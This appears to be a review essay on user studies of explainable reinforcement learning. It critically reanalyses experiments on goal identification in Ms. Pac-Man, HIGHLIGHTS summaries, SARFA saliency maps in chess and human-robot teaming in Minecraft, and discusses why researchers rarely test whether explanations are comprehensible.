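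How participants practised had no significant effect on either score, immediately after the lesson or one to one and a half days later. The abstract nevertheless states that the findings suggest better retention from viewing errors and explaining one's reasoning. This claim rests on a trend in which the two groups that wrote explanations got more routes right, on average, on the second test than on the first, while the control group got fewer. The groups did not differ significantly in this change (p = 0.59 for correct routes and p = 0.23 for regret). Only 30 people returned for the second test, including 8 of the 13 who had explained their reasoning, so the trend may partly reflect who came back.

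The null result is not strong evidence that the method fails either, because the study started with 12 to 14 people per group and Narayan estimates that at least 20, and perhaps 40, would be needed. The written explanations are more useful. Most participants who wrote them reasoned about the costs and benefits of map features, and they usually predicted better than those who copied earlier demonstrations or just restated the task. One would expect this of people who understand a policy, although the groups were again small (15 people reasoned mainly about costs and benefits, and two mainly by imitation).

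### Choosing the agent's goal from a list

The largest test of goal identification is in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, by Towers, Du and colleagues. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and the ghosts that become edible afterwards, and a third for each moment it survived. The fourth lost points for each moment it survived, so its goal was to lose a life quickly. Someone debugging an agent may well need to recognise a goal like this, even though it makes no sense to a human player.

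The 100 participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, saw four kinds of explanation: a video of the agent's past behaviour in a similar situation; text and a chart describing the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps; a sentence naming the agent's next action; and a saliency map made with SARFA, which its developers had tried on people solving chess puzzles. Participants answered four questions about each kind, for a total of 400 answers per kind. With four goals to choose from, random guessing would give 100 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 8.7.

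| Explanation | Average accuracy | Correct answers out of 400 | Standard deviations from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 213 | +13.0 |
| Forecast of rewards | 34.9% | 140 | +4.6 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 115 | +1.7 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 91 | −1.0 |

People predicted clearly better than guessing with the videos, and also with the reward forecasts when all four goals are pooled. Their advantage over guessing was borderline with the next-action sentences, and they did no better than guessing with the saliency maps.

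These calculations treat the answers as independent, but each person answered four questions per explanation, and someone who understands the videos will tend to get several right. In the published counts for the videos, 9 people got no answers right, 33 got three and 11 got all four, which leaves 24 with one and 23 with two. The variance of these scores is 1.37, compared with about 1.00 for independent answers, so the margin of error should be about 17% wider. For the reward forecasts, the paper reports people with three and four correct answers as one group, but even the least favourable split would widen the margin by only 7%. Both results easily hold with these wider margins. A more serious limit is that all the questions came from the same 20 game screens, so the ranking could change with other screens.

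With reward forecasts, participants gave about 40 more correct answers than guessing would produce, and roughly 25 of those came from the agent whose goal was to lose a life. Towers and colleagues point out that this was the only agent with negative rewards. A minus sign was therefore enough to identify it, yet participants did so in only 50.5% of cases. For the other three goals combined, they got about 90 of 300 answers right, where guessing would give 75. This is only about two standard deviations above chance.

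The next-action sentences had a similar peak, at 46.5% for the agent that tried to survive, but for a different reason. Participants chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers across all agents. Picking "survive" at that rate while ignoring the sentences would have been right for that agent 36% of the time, so about half of its apparent advantage over the 25% expected from guessing comes from a preference for one answer. For the other three goals, participants were slightly less accurate than guessing.

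With the videos, accuracy ranged from 40.5% for the dot-eating agent to 69.3% for the agent that hunted pills and ghosts. Participants mistook the dot-eating agent for the one hunting pills and ghosts in 46 answers and identified it correctly in 41. The mistake is understandable because a clip of a few seconds may show either agent eating both dots and pills. The agent that tried to lose a life was also hard to recognise. Participants identified it correctly 45 times, but thought it was hunting pills and ghosts 28 times and trying to survive 21 times.

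With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and neural networks disagree about which features matter for a goal, so people consistently misread the maps. That may be true, but if everyone guessed, the most popular answer would still be wrong for all four goals about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). The most common confusion was between losing a life and eating dots, with 37 answers where guessing would give 25. A count that high would be unusual for any one pair of goals, but the largest of twelve possible confusions is likely to be high even by chance.

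Response times added little information. For three of the explanations, correct and incorrect answers took about equally long. With the next-action sentences, correct answers took longer (p = 0.029), perhaps because people needed time to imagine how one move might serve each goal, but one such result among four tests is weak evidence. Over the whole survey, slower participants were somewhat more accurate (correlation 0.33). People rushing through a paid survey would produce the same pattern, and Towers and colleagues say they would add attention checks next time.

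### What participants could have worked out without an explanation

Towers and colleagues compared four explanations with each other and with random guessing (25%), but they don't describe a group that saw no explanation. 25% is the right baseline only if people can learn nothing about the goal from the rest of the question. Participants may have picked up clues from the game screen, for example if few dots were left and the agent was far from any ghost.

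The missing comparison matters most for the videos, because they show the agent playing. A randomly chosen clip might have revealed the goal just as well as one from a similar situation. The 53% result is good evidence that people can often infer a goal from watching behaviour, but it doesn't show that the method achieved its purpose of making the inference easier by finding a similar situation.

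*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) includes the missing kind of comparison. Developers often adjust a language model with reinforcement learning, using a reward that scores its answers, and it can be hard to tell what the reward encourages. The paper presents software that describes such a reward as a short list of plain-language objectives, such as longer answers or more specific advice. For each objective, the software picks a few examples that show how the model's answers to the same prompt changed during training. The examples must follow the overall trend and cover different topics.

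Participants saw either these examples or randomly selected ones, and chose the agent's objective from four options. They were right 39.9% of the time with the selected examples and 25.5% with the random ones. If the published margins of ±6.5 and ±5.8 points are 95% confidence intervals, each figure is based on a little over 200 answers. Guessing would give 25%, so people learned nothing measurable from the random examples. Corrected for guessing, the 39.9% score means that participants who saw the selected examples knew about 20% of the answers, compared with 37% for the Ms. Pac-Man videos.

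The two results are not directly comparable, because the answer options and the source of the correct answers differed. Towers and colleagues wrote the rewards themselves, so they knew each agent's goal. In this part of Chen and colleagues' work, the objectives were descriptions that their software had produced. A correct answer shows that the examples illustrate the description well, but not that the description fits the real reward. Chen and colleagues tested that separately, for example by training new models on the descriptions. The low accuracy is still sobering, because these participants were reading plain-language text and didn't need to know anything about neural networks.

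### Confidence and ratings compared with correct answers

After every goal question, Towers and colleagues asked participants how confident they were. After each set of four questions, they asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how well the explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal. The table below combines "very confident" with "confident", and "very unconfident" with "unconfident", because few people chose the extremes. The number of answers is in brackets.

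| Explanation | Accuracy when unconfident | When neutral | When confident | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 38% (37) | 49% (92) | 57% (271) | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards | 35% (88) | 33% (132) | 37% (180) | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 33% (51) | 29% (129) | 28% (220) | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 18% (97) | 25% (115) | 24% (188) | 3.23 |

With the videos, people were more often right when they were more confident. For the next-action sentences, the safer conclusion is that confidence was unrelated to accuracy, although Towers and colleagues report that accuracy fell as confidence rose. Accuracy was almost identical at the three middle levels of confidence (28.6%, 28.7% and 29.7%). The apparent decline comes from 9 very unconfident answers and 48 very confident ones, and the difference in accuracy between those two groups is well within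 the range of chance.

The evidence of overconfidence is stronger. Participants were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, but only 38% of those were correct. Without the videos, the figure falls to 29%, compared with 28% for answers given with little confidence. Few people would say they were confident if they thought they had a one-in-four chance of being right, although the word doesn't correspond to an exact probability.

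Participants rated their understanding highest with the videos, which also produced the highest accuracy, but the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy for the other explanations. The reward forecasts came last in rated understanding but second in accuracy. The next-action sentences were rated within 0.06 points of the videos, although participants were right about half as often with them. A team that chose by ratings alone would have little reason to prefer the videos to a sentence such as "Ms. Pac-Man will move left", which everyone can understand but which gives almost no information about her goal. Participants may have rated the sentence's clarity, even though the question was about the goal.

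Madumal and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. Their short causal explanation improved predictions, but it did not significantly raise ratings for understanding compared with no explanation (0.33 points higher out of 5, p = 0.50) or the list of variables (0.40 points higher, p = 0.32). A larger study might have detected a difference. The causal explanation was rated significantly higher for being sufficiently detailed, but it did not significantly raise ratings of trust in the agent.

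Both studies therefore give reasons not to replace tests with ratings when comparing explanations. The Ms. Pac-Man study provides little evidence on the separate question of whether ratings can identify which people have understood. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between most of the overall ratings and accuracy, but when people are mostly guessing, their scores differ mainly by luck, and no rating could predict them. This was the case for the next-action sentences and the saliency maps, and largely for the reward forecasts.

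Even for the videos, four questions are too few to measure a person's understanding well. The distribution of scores above gives a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of roughly 0.36, so even a perfect rating of understanding would correlate with the test score at only about 0.6. Towers and colleagues suggest showing each person three kinds of explanation with ten or twelve questions each, which would raise the reliability to about 0.6 and test the ratings more fairly.

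## Tests of whether explanations help people find faults, choose agents and work with them

Most people who want an explanation need it to do something, such as repair an agent, decide whether to install it or work beside it. Some researchers therefore measure whether participants found the fault, chose the better agent, solved the puzzle or completed a task with the agent's help. Explanations have improved some of these scores, but in other cases they made no difference or slowed people down.

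Being able to predict an agent isn't enough for such jobs. Suppose a second warehouse robot does follow the short tree, so it turns back to charge with 15 moves left, even though its drop-off is one move away and it could have delivered first. An engineer with a copy of the tree will predict that the robot turns back, but she will find the fault only if she also notices that it had a better move. People can also do such a job without being able to predict the agent. For example, a manager can pick the better of two robots by comparing their delivery figures.

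Gyevnar and Towers treat debugging and teamwork as the two main uses of explanations. But for debugging, they propose measuring response time and the four kinds of prediction, none of which requires anyone to find a fault.

### Choosing the better agent

In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) tested their video summaries of the moments with the widest gaps between Q-values. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents then averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice. For comparison, they also saw summaries made of random clips and summaries made of the first clips from an agent's play, which is what people would see if they watched until they ran out of time.

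Amir and Amir report the results as odds ratios. If p is the share of correct choices with one kind of summary and q is the share with another, then

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 2.38 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12.09 times as high as with first clips. If 60% of choices were correct with random clips, for example, 78% would be correct with HIGHLIGHTS. (The printed p-value for the comparison with random clips is 0.001, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.008.) The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game one. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the odds ratio against random clips was 3.06 for the basic method and 5.15 for the version that avoids near-duplicate clips.

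The first clips were most misleading when people compared the worst agent with the best. Participants' comments suggest that the best agent took more risks at the start, and some people expected those risks to end its game. Watching an agent for a few minutes, the obvious way to judge it, may therefore be a poor one.

In the second experiment, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident, so they did not seem to know when a summary had helped them. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary are unaware of what it leaves out. People can also choose correctly without understanding much about an agent. One participant preferred an agent because it was eating ghosts and so earning more points, which is a good reason to choose it but doesn't explain why it acts as it does.

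Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested whether saliency maps add anything to such summaries. They trained three neural agents to play Pac-Man, one on the standard reward, one on a reward for power pills only, and one with an extra penalty for being eaten. They ranked moments by the gap between the highest and second-highest Q-values, rather than the highest and lowest, because agents with nine joystick actions may rarely try some of them, which makes the lowest Q-value unreliable.

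The study divided 133 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk into four groups. Two groups watched clips of important moments and two watched random clips, and one group of each kind also saw a green saliency map over the video. Participants picked up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for correct objects and losing them for wrong ones. Then they chose the better agent in each of three pairs, where guessing would be right 50% of the time on average.

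| What the group saw | Correct choices of agent | Score for picking objects | Satisfaction while picking objects (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 54% | 1.50 | 3.17 |
| Random clips with saliency maps | 65% | 0.73 | 3.12 |
| Important moments | 70% | 2.50 | 3.63 |
| Important moments with saliency maps | 71% | 2.55 | 3.52 |

Seeing an agent's important moments helped people pick the right objects, both without saliency maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). It also improved their choice of agent, but significantly only in the groups without maps (p = 0.014). Saliency maps produced no significant gain on either task. Their most promising result was a rise from 54% to 65% with random clips (p = 0.062).

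Even that result is weaker than it looks, because the tests appear to be one-sided, so they could detect only improvement. A two-sided test would give p of about 0.12. For picking objects, the same kind of test of maps added to random clips gave p = 0.965. A one-sided test for worse performance would give p of about 0.035, and a two-sided test about 0.07, so the maps may have made people worse at the task.

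One possible reason is that participants ignored the maps. On average, fewer than one in three of their written justifications mentioned the green highlighting. Others may have misread the highlighting. In pilot studies, some viewers thought well of an agent whose attention was spread over the screen because it seemed to be considering more information, when it had not yet learned what mattered. Moving maps are also hard to follow. A later study, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), used still images instead of videos for participants who saw reward charts, because the charts take time to read.

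Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, argue that existing summaries are of limited use for comparing agents. Summaries of two warehouse robots might look alike because both robots turn back at the point of no return, even if one wastes time on needless charging. Amitai and Amir instead show situations in which the two agents would choose different actions. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) also uses contrasts, and its participants rank several robots as well as choosing between two.

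In a related task, *From Actions to Words* (2025) has participants match a summary to a video of the agent it describes. One group reads text summaries and the other watches HIGHLIGHTS clips. The results are harder to interpret than those from a choice between agents, because people who watched clips might recognise similar movements in the video without being able to describe the agent's strategy, while people who read text must work out what the strategy would look like.

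### Finding faults

A researcher can test debugging by giving participants an agent with a known fault. The score needs to include false alarms, since someone who calls every unusual move a fault will find all the real ones. If three of ten clips show a fault, a participant who flags all ten has a 100% hit rate and a 100% false-alarm rate.

Summaries based on Q-values can miss important states because, as Amir and Amir warn, a poor agent may not recognise them. If a robot's value estimates are wrong near the point of no return, it may assign nearly equal values to moving east and west there. A summary of the states with the widest gaps between action values will then leave out the moments that engineers need to see.

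One remedy is to let people query an agent's behaviour themselves. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, which answers such queries with video clips. Its developers compared it with HIGHLIGHTS on how well people identified faults in agents that drive on a highway, and expected repeated exploration to help. This is plausible because an engineer who suspects a fault can ask for more cases of it, such as every clip in which the robot turned away from a nearby drop-off, while a fixed summary may contain only one such clip or none.

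Other researchers have asked people to find an agent's weaknesses. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 82 people judged agents' capabilities and limitations from summaries of different kinds of moment, including frequent and infrequent states and states where the agent was certain or uncertain what to do. According to Huber and colleagues' review of earlier work, summaries chosen by such criteria helped people identify situations in which an agent needed more training. This helps with debugging, but an engineer would still have to find out why the agent does badly in those situations.

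In the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, only people who had seen reward bars noticed the flaw in the penalties their agent expected, which is some evidence that the bars helped them find it. However, they mentioned the flaw spontaneously in their descriptions, so the experiment can't show how many of the others would have found it if told to look for one.

### Three measures for working with an agent

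Gyevnar and Towers distinguish three ways of working with an agent. In oversight, people observe or instruct it. In support, the agent helps them with their own task. In cooperation, both act in the same environment. The measures that Gyevnar and Towers propose for all three have different drawbacks.

| Measure | In the warehouse | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion: the score or reward that people and agents achieve | Parcels that a worker and the robot deliver in an hour | A team may do well without an explanation |
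| Conflict between agents: how often they miscommunicate, attempt the same sub-task or get in each other's way | Times the worker and the robot block each other in the aisle | Difficult to measure |
| Time taken | Minutes until they have cleared the day's parcels | Very noisy, and not necessarily related to how effective the explanation is |

The first drawback is a reason to include a group without explanations, which Gyevnar and Towers recommend for every study. They add that this group could instead read a plain description of the agent's next action. If the worker does as well after reading "The robot will go west" as after reading about its battery, giving the reason for the turn did not improve the team's performance.

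Conflict is hard to measure partly because researchers have to decide what counts as conflict. A worker who steps aside to let the robot pass has avoided a collision but has also lost time. An explanation can also reduce the number of conflicts for the wrong reason, for example by making people so nervous that they stay out of the aisle.

### Chess puzzles with saliency maps

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, tested whether saliency maps help people solve chess puzzles. They showed 15 puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of good club players. Each puzzle came either without a map or with one of three kinds of map, which marked the pieces that mattered to the move chosen by Stockfish, a strong chess program.

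Their own method, SARFA, removes one piece at a time and compares the program's Q-values before and after:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Here â is the chosen move, s is the original position and s′ is the position without the piece. P converts the Q-values of all moves into shares that add up to 1, so Δp is high if the chosen move loses much of its advantage when the piece is removed. D measures how much the removal changes the shares of the other moves relative to one another. The piece's saliency S is high only if Δp and K are both high. A piece with a Δp of 0.6 scores 0.72 if K is 0.9, but 0.30 if K is 0.2. A queen that makes every move more valuable by the same amount gets a low score, because losing it doesn't change which move is best.

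| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Method of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Method of Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Players solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles with SARFA than without a map. Puri and colleagues report no significance tests, but if each condition received a quarter of the 600 possible answers, the gap would be about 2.9 standard errors. This estimate treats the answers as independent, which overstates the evidence because each player solved several puzzles.

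The other two maps apparently did more harm than good. Players were faster with the maps of Greydanus and colleagues than without a map, but they solved fewer puzzles, so measuring only time would have made these maps look successful. Puri and colleagues say the maps confused people by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic.

According to the text, the third map, from Iyer and colleagues, was marginally better than no map, but in the table it is by far the worst. According to the introduction, SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and reduced time by 31% over existing approaches, but neither figure follows from the table.

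The version of Stockfish used here finds moves by searching ahead and scoring positions with hand-made rules, so the experiment did not test an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The map also worked as a hint, because Stockfish had already found the solution and the map showed players which pieces to look at. An arrow showing the move would presumably have raised accuracy close to 100% without teaching players anything about Stockfish. The experiment shows that SARFA can help skilled players find a move, but it didn't test whether they understood why the program chose it or could solve the next puzzle unaided.

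### Why SARFA helped in chess but not in Ms. Pac-Man

People who saw SARFA maps did no better than chance in the goal identification study by Towers, Du and colleagues. This is one of the clearest failures in this area, although SARFA also has one of the clearest successes.

| | Chess | Ms. Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Stockfish | Four agents, each trained on a different reward |
| Participants | 40 chess players | 100 people recruited online |
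| What the map marks | Pieces | Areas of the screen |
| Question | What is the best move? | What is the agent's goal? |
| Accuracy with the map | 72% | 22.5% |
| Accuracy to compare it with | 57% without a map | 25% by guessing |

The question participants were asked probably accounts for an important part of the difference. SARFA marks what matters to a single move, which suits a chess puzzle because the player has to find one move. Players already know that the program's goal is to win, and they can check an idea by working through the replies. But a viewer of Ms. Pac-Man has to infer the agent's goal. A bright patch near a ghost could mean that the goal is to eat the ghost, avoid it or be caught by it, and the viewer can't tell which from one picture.

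The audience may matter too. A club player who sees a highlighted rook and bishop can recall familiar tactics that use both, whereas a beginner would see only two highlighted pieces. The form of the input could also matter, because chess pieces are separate objects with fixed meanings, unlike regions of a screen.

These explanations are hard to separate because the studies differ in every row of the table. Huber and colleagues' results suggest that asking a different question would not have been enough, since saliency maps added little even when people only had to choose the better Pac-Man player. But they used another kind of saliency map, so this evidence is indirect. A more direct test would be to show SARFA maps to strong and weak players of the same game and ask both groups for the best move and the agent's goal. For now, the chess result supports using SARFA to give hints to good chess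 players, and the Ms. Pac-Man result counts against using it to tell the general public what an agent is trying to do.

### Building a house with a robot

An explanation can improve people's answers about an agent without improving their work with it. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested the same explanations for both effects in the game Minecraft. A simulated robot collected materials and crafted parts while a person built a house from 89 objects. The robot's policy consisted of small decision trees, each with four possible outcomes. The researchers designed the trees by hand to stand in for ones that a learning algorithm might produce, so the explanations were completely faithful.

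In the first experiment, 48 people each watched three versions of the game: one with no explanation, one with a short status phrase giving the result of the robot's decision, and one with the full tree and its active branches highlighted. Every two minutes, the researchers paused the game and asked multiple-choice questions. Both explanations helped people understand how the robot was making decisions (p < 0.05 for the phrase and p < 0.001 for the tree). Only the tree significantly improved their predictions of what the robot would do next or in other circumstances.

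In the second experiment, 30 other people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft built the house with the robot, once under each condition, and Paleja and colleagues measured how long they took. The researchers noticed that participants fell into two clusters when they built the house alone, and called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

Novices finished significantly faster with the status phrase than with no explanation or with the tree. The tree, which had been the better explanation in the question test, gave them no significant benefit. Experts were slower with explanations than without (p < 0.05). They were also slower when the robot showed both its own policy and its estimate of what they were doing than when it showed only its policy.

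Paleja and colleagues suggest that skilled players could already anticipate a helpful robot, so reading about it took more attention than it saved. The same could happen in the warehouse, where a worker who has shared an aisle with the robot for a year would gain little from a screen that explains each turn but would still have to stop and look at it. In the question test, by contrast, people only had to watch, so reading the tree didn't take them away from a job.

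But the finding about experts is fairly weak. The test has 33 degrees of freedom, as it would if each of the 17 experts were counted twice, once for each explanation, against the same run without explanations. An unusually fast run without explanations would then count against both explanations. Paleja and colleagues also made the decision to split the sample after looking at the data, although they based the split on a separate building task rather than on the results they wanted to explain.

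Novices and experts gave similar ratings, so the questionnaire did not show the difference between the groups. Overall, people rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better partner than the robot with no explanation. If the engineers had relied on these ratings, they would have given everyone the tree, even though it helped neither group finish sooner.

### Experts and working systems

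Many of the "experts" in these experiments are people who are good at a game. Paleja and colleagues' experts were Minecraft players aged 18 to 23, and Puri and colleagues' participants were chess players. Puri and colleagues also recruited three stronger players, rated above 2200, to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA matched their choices better than the other two methods, but these players only provided the standard for judging the saliency maps and did not use the maps themselves.

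In Huber and colleagues' study, 19 participants had taken a course in AI or done research in it. Seventeen of them remained in the agent-choice task, and those who saw saliency maps did better than those who didn't. Out of three choices, they averaged 2.25 correct when the maps were added to random clips and 2.5 when the maps were added to important moments, compared with 1.6 for important moments alone. This fits the pilot studies, in which people who knew about deep learning found the maps easier to read. But each group had only four or five people, so one different answer would change a group's average by at least 0.2, and the researchers did not test the difference.

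NetEase engineers found a programming error using TabularSHAP, which is a better example of developers working on their own agent. However, Xiong and colleagues don't describe any comparison with engineers who lacked the explanation.

This kind of evidence would be especially valuable from people who have to act on an agent's decisions, such as the drivers and doctors Huber and colleagues mention when explaining why the field matters. A doctor who fully understands a recommended treatment may still make the same choice as before, or be persuaded to accept a bad recommendation. *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning* (Moll and Dorsch, 2025) found that researchers rarely measure whether explanations improve people's decisions.

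## Why comprehensibility is rarely measured

Nobody seems to have published a survey or interviews asking XRL authors why they ran no user study. A few researchers give reasons in their papers, mainly cost and the lack of an agreed definition of interpretability. Reviewers have also noticed that some authors treat certain kinds of explanation as inherently readable. Other possible reasons, such as habits from supervised learning and fear of a null result, are plausible guesses. The evidence suggests that paying participants is a smaller obstacle than finding the time and skill to design a good test, at least when members of the public can take part.

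### The price of 100 participants

Kohler and colleagues say that user studies are costly because they take time, need varied participants and must meet ethics requirements, but they give no figure. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues paid 100 participants £5 each, or £500 in total, before platform fees and staff time. The median participant took 14 minutes and 8 seconds, so the pay was about £21 an hour.

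*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) reports interviews with 17 researchers in AI safety and ethics, one of whom said computational work costs less than $1,000 per paper. An extra £500 is noticeable on that budget, but few funded laboratories would find it prohibitive.

However, a £500 study of 100 people could easily miss a real effect. If half the participants saw a new explanation, half saw none, and the explanation raised test scores by 0.3 standard deviations, the study would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 175 people per group and cost £1,750 at the same rate.

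User studies cost more when the participants must be specialists. *SoK* (2022), a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, notes that security analysts' time is expensive and that many researchers test fidelity or efficiency instead of running user studies. Only 14% of the work it reviews includes a user study, and the median number of participants is eight. According to *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), researchers usually wait until a system is a late prototype before running user studies, because the studies take so much time and money. But the price of specialists can't explain much of the shortage of user studies in XRL, because most of the papers in Wells and Bednarz's review used video games, and it is easy to find people who can follow a game such as Ms. Pac-Man.

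Preparing a study probably costs more than paying the participants. Before recruiting anyone, Towers and colleagues had to design four rewards, train an agent on each for 10 million steps, generate explanations for 20 game screens under each of the four goals, obtain ethics approval, and write instructions and comprehension checks. Several participants still said that the task or the explanations confused them, and the researchers would spend longer on the descriptions next time. If such preparation took one researcher a month and cost £3,000, that would be six times the cost of the participants.

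### Barriers in a neighbouring field

The closest thing to a survey of XRL authors is the other half of Bo and colleagues' work, a questionnaire completed by 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics. They rated how much certain barriers had affected their research with people, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). The 32 technical researchers among them probably resemble XRL authors most.

| Barrier | Technical researchers | All respondents |
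|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Ethics compliance | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Effect on publication | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Time is the biggest obstacle by a clear margin. One interviewee described a colleague who ran large studies with people and wanted to go back to computational benchmarks, which can give a good result within a few months. Technical researchers rated uncertainty about methods almost as high as funding, while sociotechnical researchers, who run such studies more often, rated it only 0.9. This fits the idea that skill in designing studies matters about as much as money.

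A lack of money can still stop an ambitious project. Another interviewee had to abandon a neuroscience-based study, estimated to cost $300,000, after losing a grant. The main burden of ethics review is the time it takes, and interviewees from companies and non-profits said their organisations may have no review process at all.

These answers are only indirect evidence about XRL. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, and their definition of research with people includes interviews and fieldwork as well as experiments. Respondents may also have found it easier to admit a lack of time than a lack of interest. Elsewhere in the survey, technical researchers saw less advantage than sociotechnical researchers did in using human methods over others.

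### No agreed definition and no answer key

Kohler and colleagues' second reason is that "interpretable policy" has no clear definition, so any claim about interpretability depends on the definition chosen. They think this would make research difficult even with access to participants. But a researcher can pick one definition and test it, as Madumal and colleagues did when they asked people to predict an agent's next action. Computed proxies need a definition too, and Kohler and colleagues chose two for theirs, so the lack of an agreed definition doesn't explain why researchers prefer computation to participants.

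User studies are less rewarding because other researchers can't easily compare the results with their own. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), the preprint of the review by Nauta and colleagues, quotes a complaint that results from user studies are "rarely replicable or even comparable".

Some questions about an agent also have no known correct answer. Researchers can check what the warehouse robot did next more easily than why it did it. One worker might say that it turned west because its battery was low, and another because the charger was close. Both explanations fit the Q-values. Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective method for finding an agent's "true" sub-goal. Towers, Du and colleagues say that the lack of labelled correct answers makes explanations harder to test in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, and that earlier researchers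 therefore mostly asked people to predict the agent's next action.

The lack of an answer key may explain which tests researchers choose, but it explains less well why most run none. If it were the main cause, user studies should be rarer in XRL than in explainable AI generally. Towers and colleagues report that the journal version of Milani and colleagues' survey found user studies in 16 of 74 XRL papers, or 22%. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nauta and colleagues found evaluations with users in one in five papers on explainable AI. The samples differ, but they give no sign that user studies are rarer in XRL, so the main causes are probably common to both fields.

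(The "fewer than 1%" in that title is not a good estimate. Suh and colleagues divided 128 confirmed studies by 18,254 papers, but they had read only the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation". "User study" was not one of their search phrases.)

### Habits and tools from supervised learning

Just over half of the papers in Milani and colleagues' classification explain single actions by features of the current state, an approach that comes from work on classifiers. Researchers who borrow such a method can easily borrow its tests too, since a fidelity score counts matches with the agent's actions just as an accuracy score counts a classifier's correct labels.

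Researchers may choose their tests out of habit, but this is conjecture. If they do, user studies should be rarer for these methods than for explanations of long-run behaviour. Milani and colleagues report only the total number of user studies, so their count can't test this.

Benchmarks make computed tests even more convenient. XRL-Bench, by Xiong and colleagues, supplies trained agents, ready-made explanation methods and recorded play, including about 219,000 state-action pairs from the game Lunar Lander. With a few lines of code, a researcher can score a new method for fidelity and stability, but not for comprehensibility. The benchmark dates from 2024, so it can't have caused the shortage of comprehensibility tests that earlier surveys found, but it may help prolong that shortage.

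A benchmark for comprehension, with shared agents, explanations and tested questions, would save much of the preparation that Towers and colleagues had to do. In 2022, Milani and colleagues called for benchmarks that include human evaluation. They knew of only one with a principled method for human evaluation, and it was for agents that learn from hard-to-define rewards, not for explanations.

### Explanations that seem readable by nature

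Some authors see no need to test comprehensibility. After setting aside 16 irrelevant papers, Suh and colleagues scored 237 whose titles or abstracts suggested human evaluation. They found that 109 contained none. Some authors said their method was explainable by design. Others had trained it on data from people or compared its output with human labels, and treated that as sufficient. Many implied that their explanations were obviously clear because they were short or in ordinary language. Suh and colleagues do not report how many papers gave each reason.

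Some XRL papers make the same assumption. Mansour and colleagues showed in 2022 that a small oblique tree can always solve a certain kind of maze, and concluded that interpretability and performance need not conflict in mazes. Kohler and colleagues criticise the paper, asking how anyone can be sure that such trees are interpretable. The temporal logic papers that Siu and colleagues reviewed also took readability for granted.

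This is the best-documented reason apart from cost, and it could apply to much of the field, since many XRL explanations are themselves policies, such as trees or programs. It applies less well to saliency maps, which critics have long called subjective. It may also be more a justification than a cause, since an author who ran out of time for a user study could still write that a decision tree needs none.

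### Publication and the risk of a null result

Bo and colleagues' respondents rated publication and career effects lowest of the barriers in the table. This is evidence against the idea that journals and conferences penalize research with people, but researchers who can publish without a user study also have no reason to call publication a barrier. Suh and colleagues urge reviewers to push back when authors claim explainability with little evidence, which suggests that many reviewers let such claims through.

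Pressure can also come from a PhD adviser. One doctoral student told Bo and colleagues that their adviser only wanted to improve on benchmarks, so the student had to fit in the work they cared about while making the PhD look like ordinary AI research.

A user study can also make a new method look bad. In the goal identification study, accuracy with three of the four explanations was close to guessing for most goals. A result like that could get a paper rejected if its main contribution is the explanation, whereas omitting the study carries little risk. Even if the explanation works, a small study may well miss the benefit, as the calculation for 100 participants shows.

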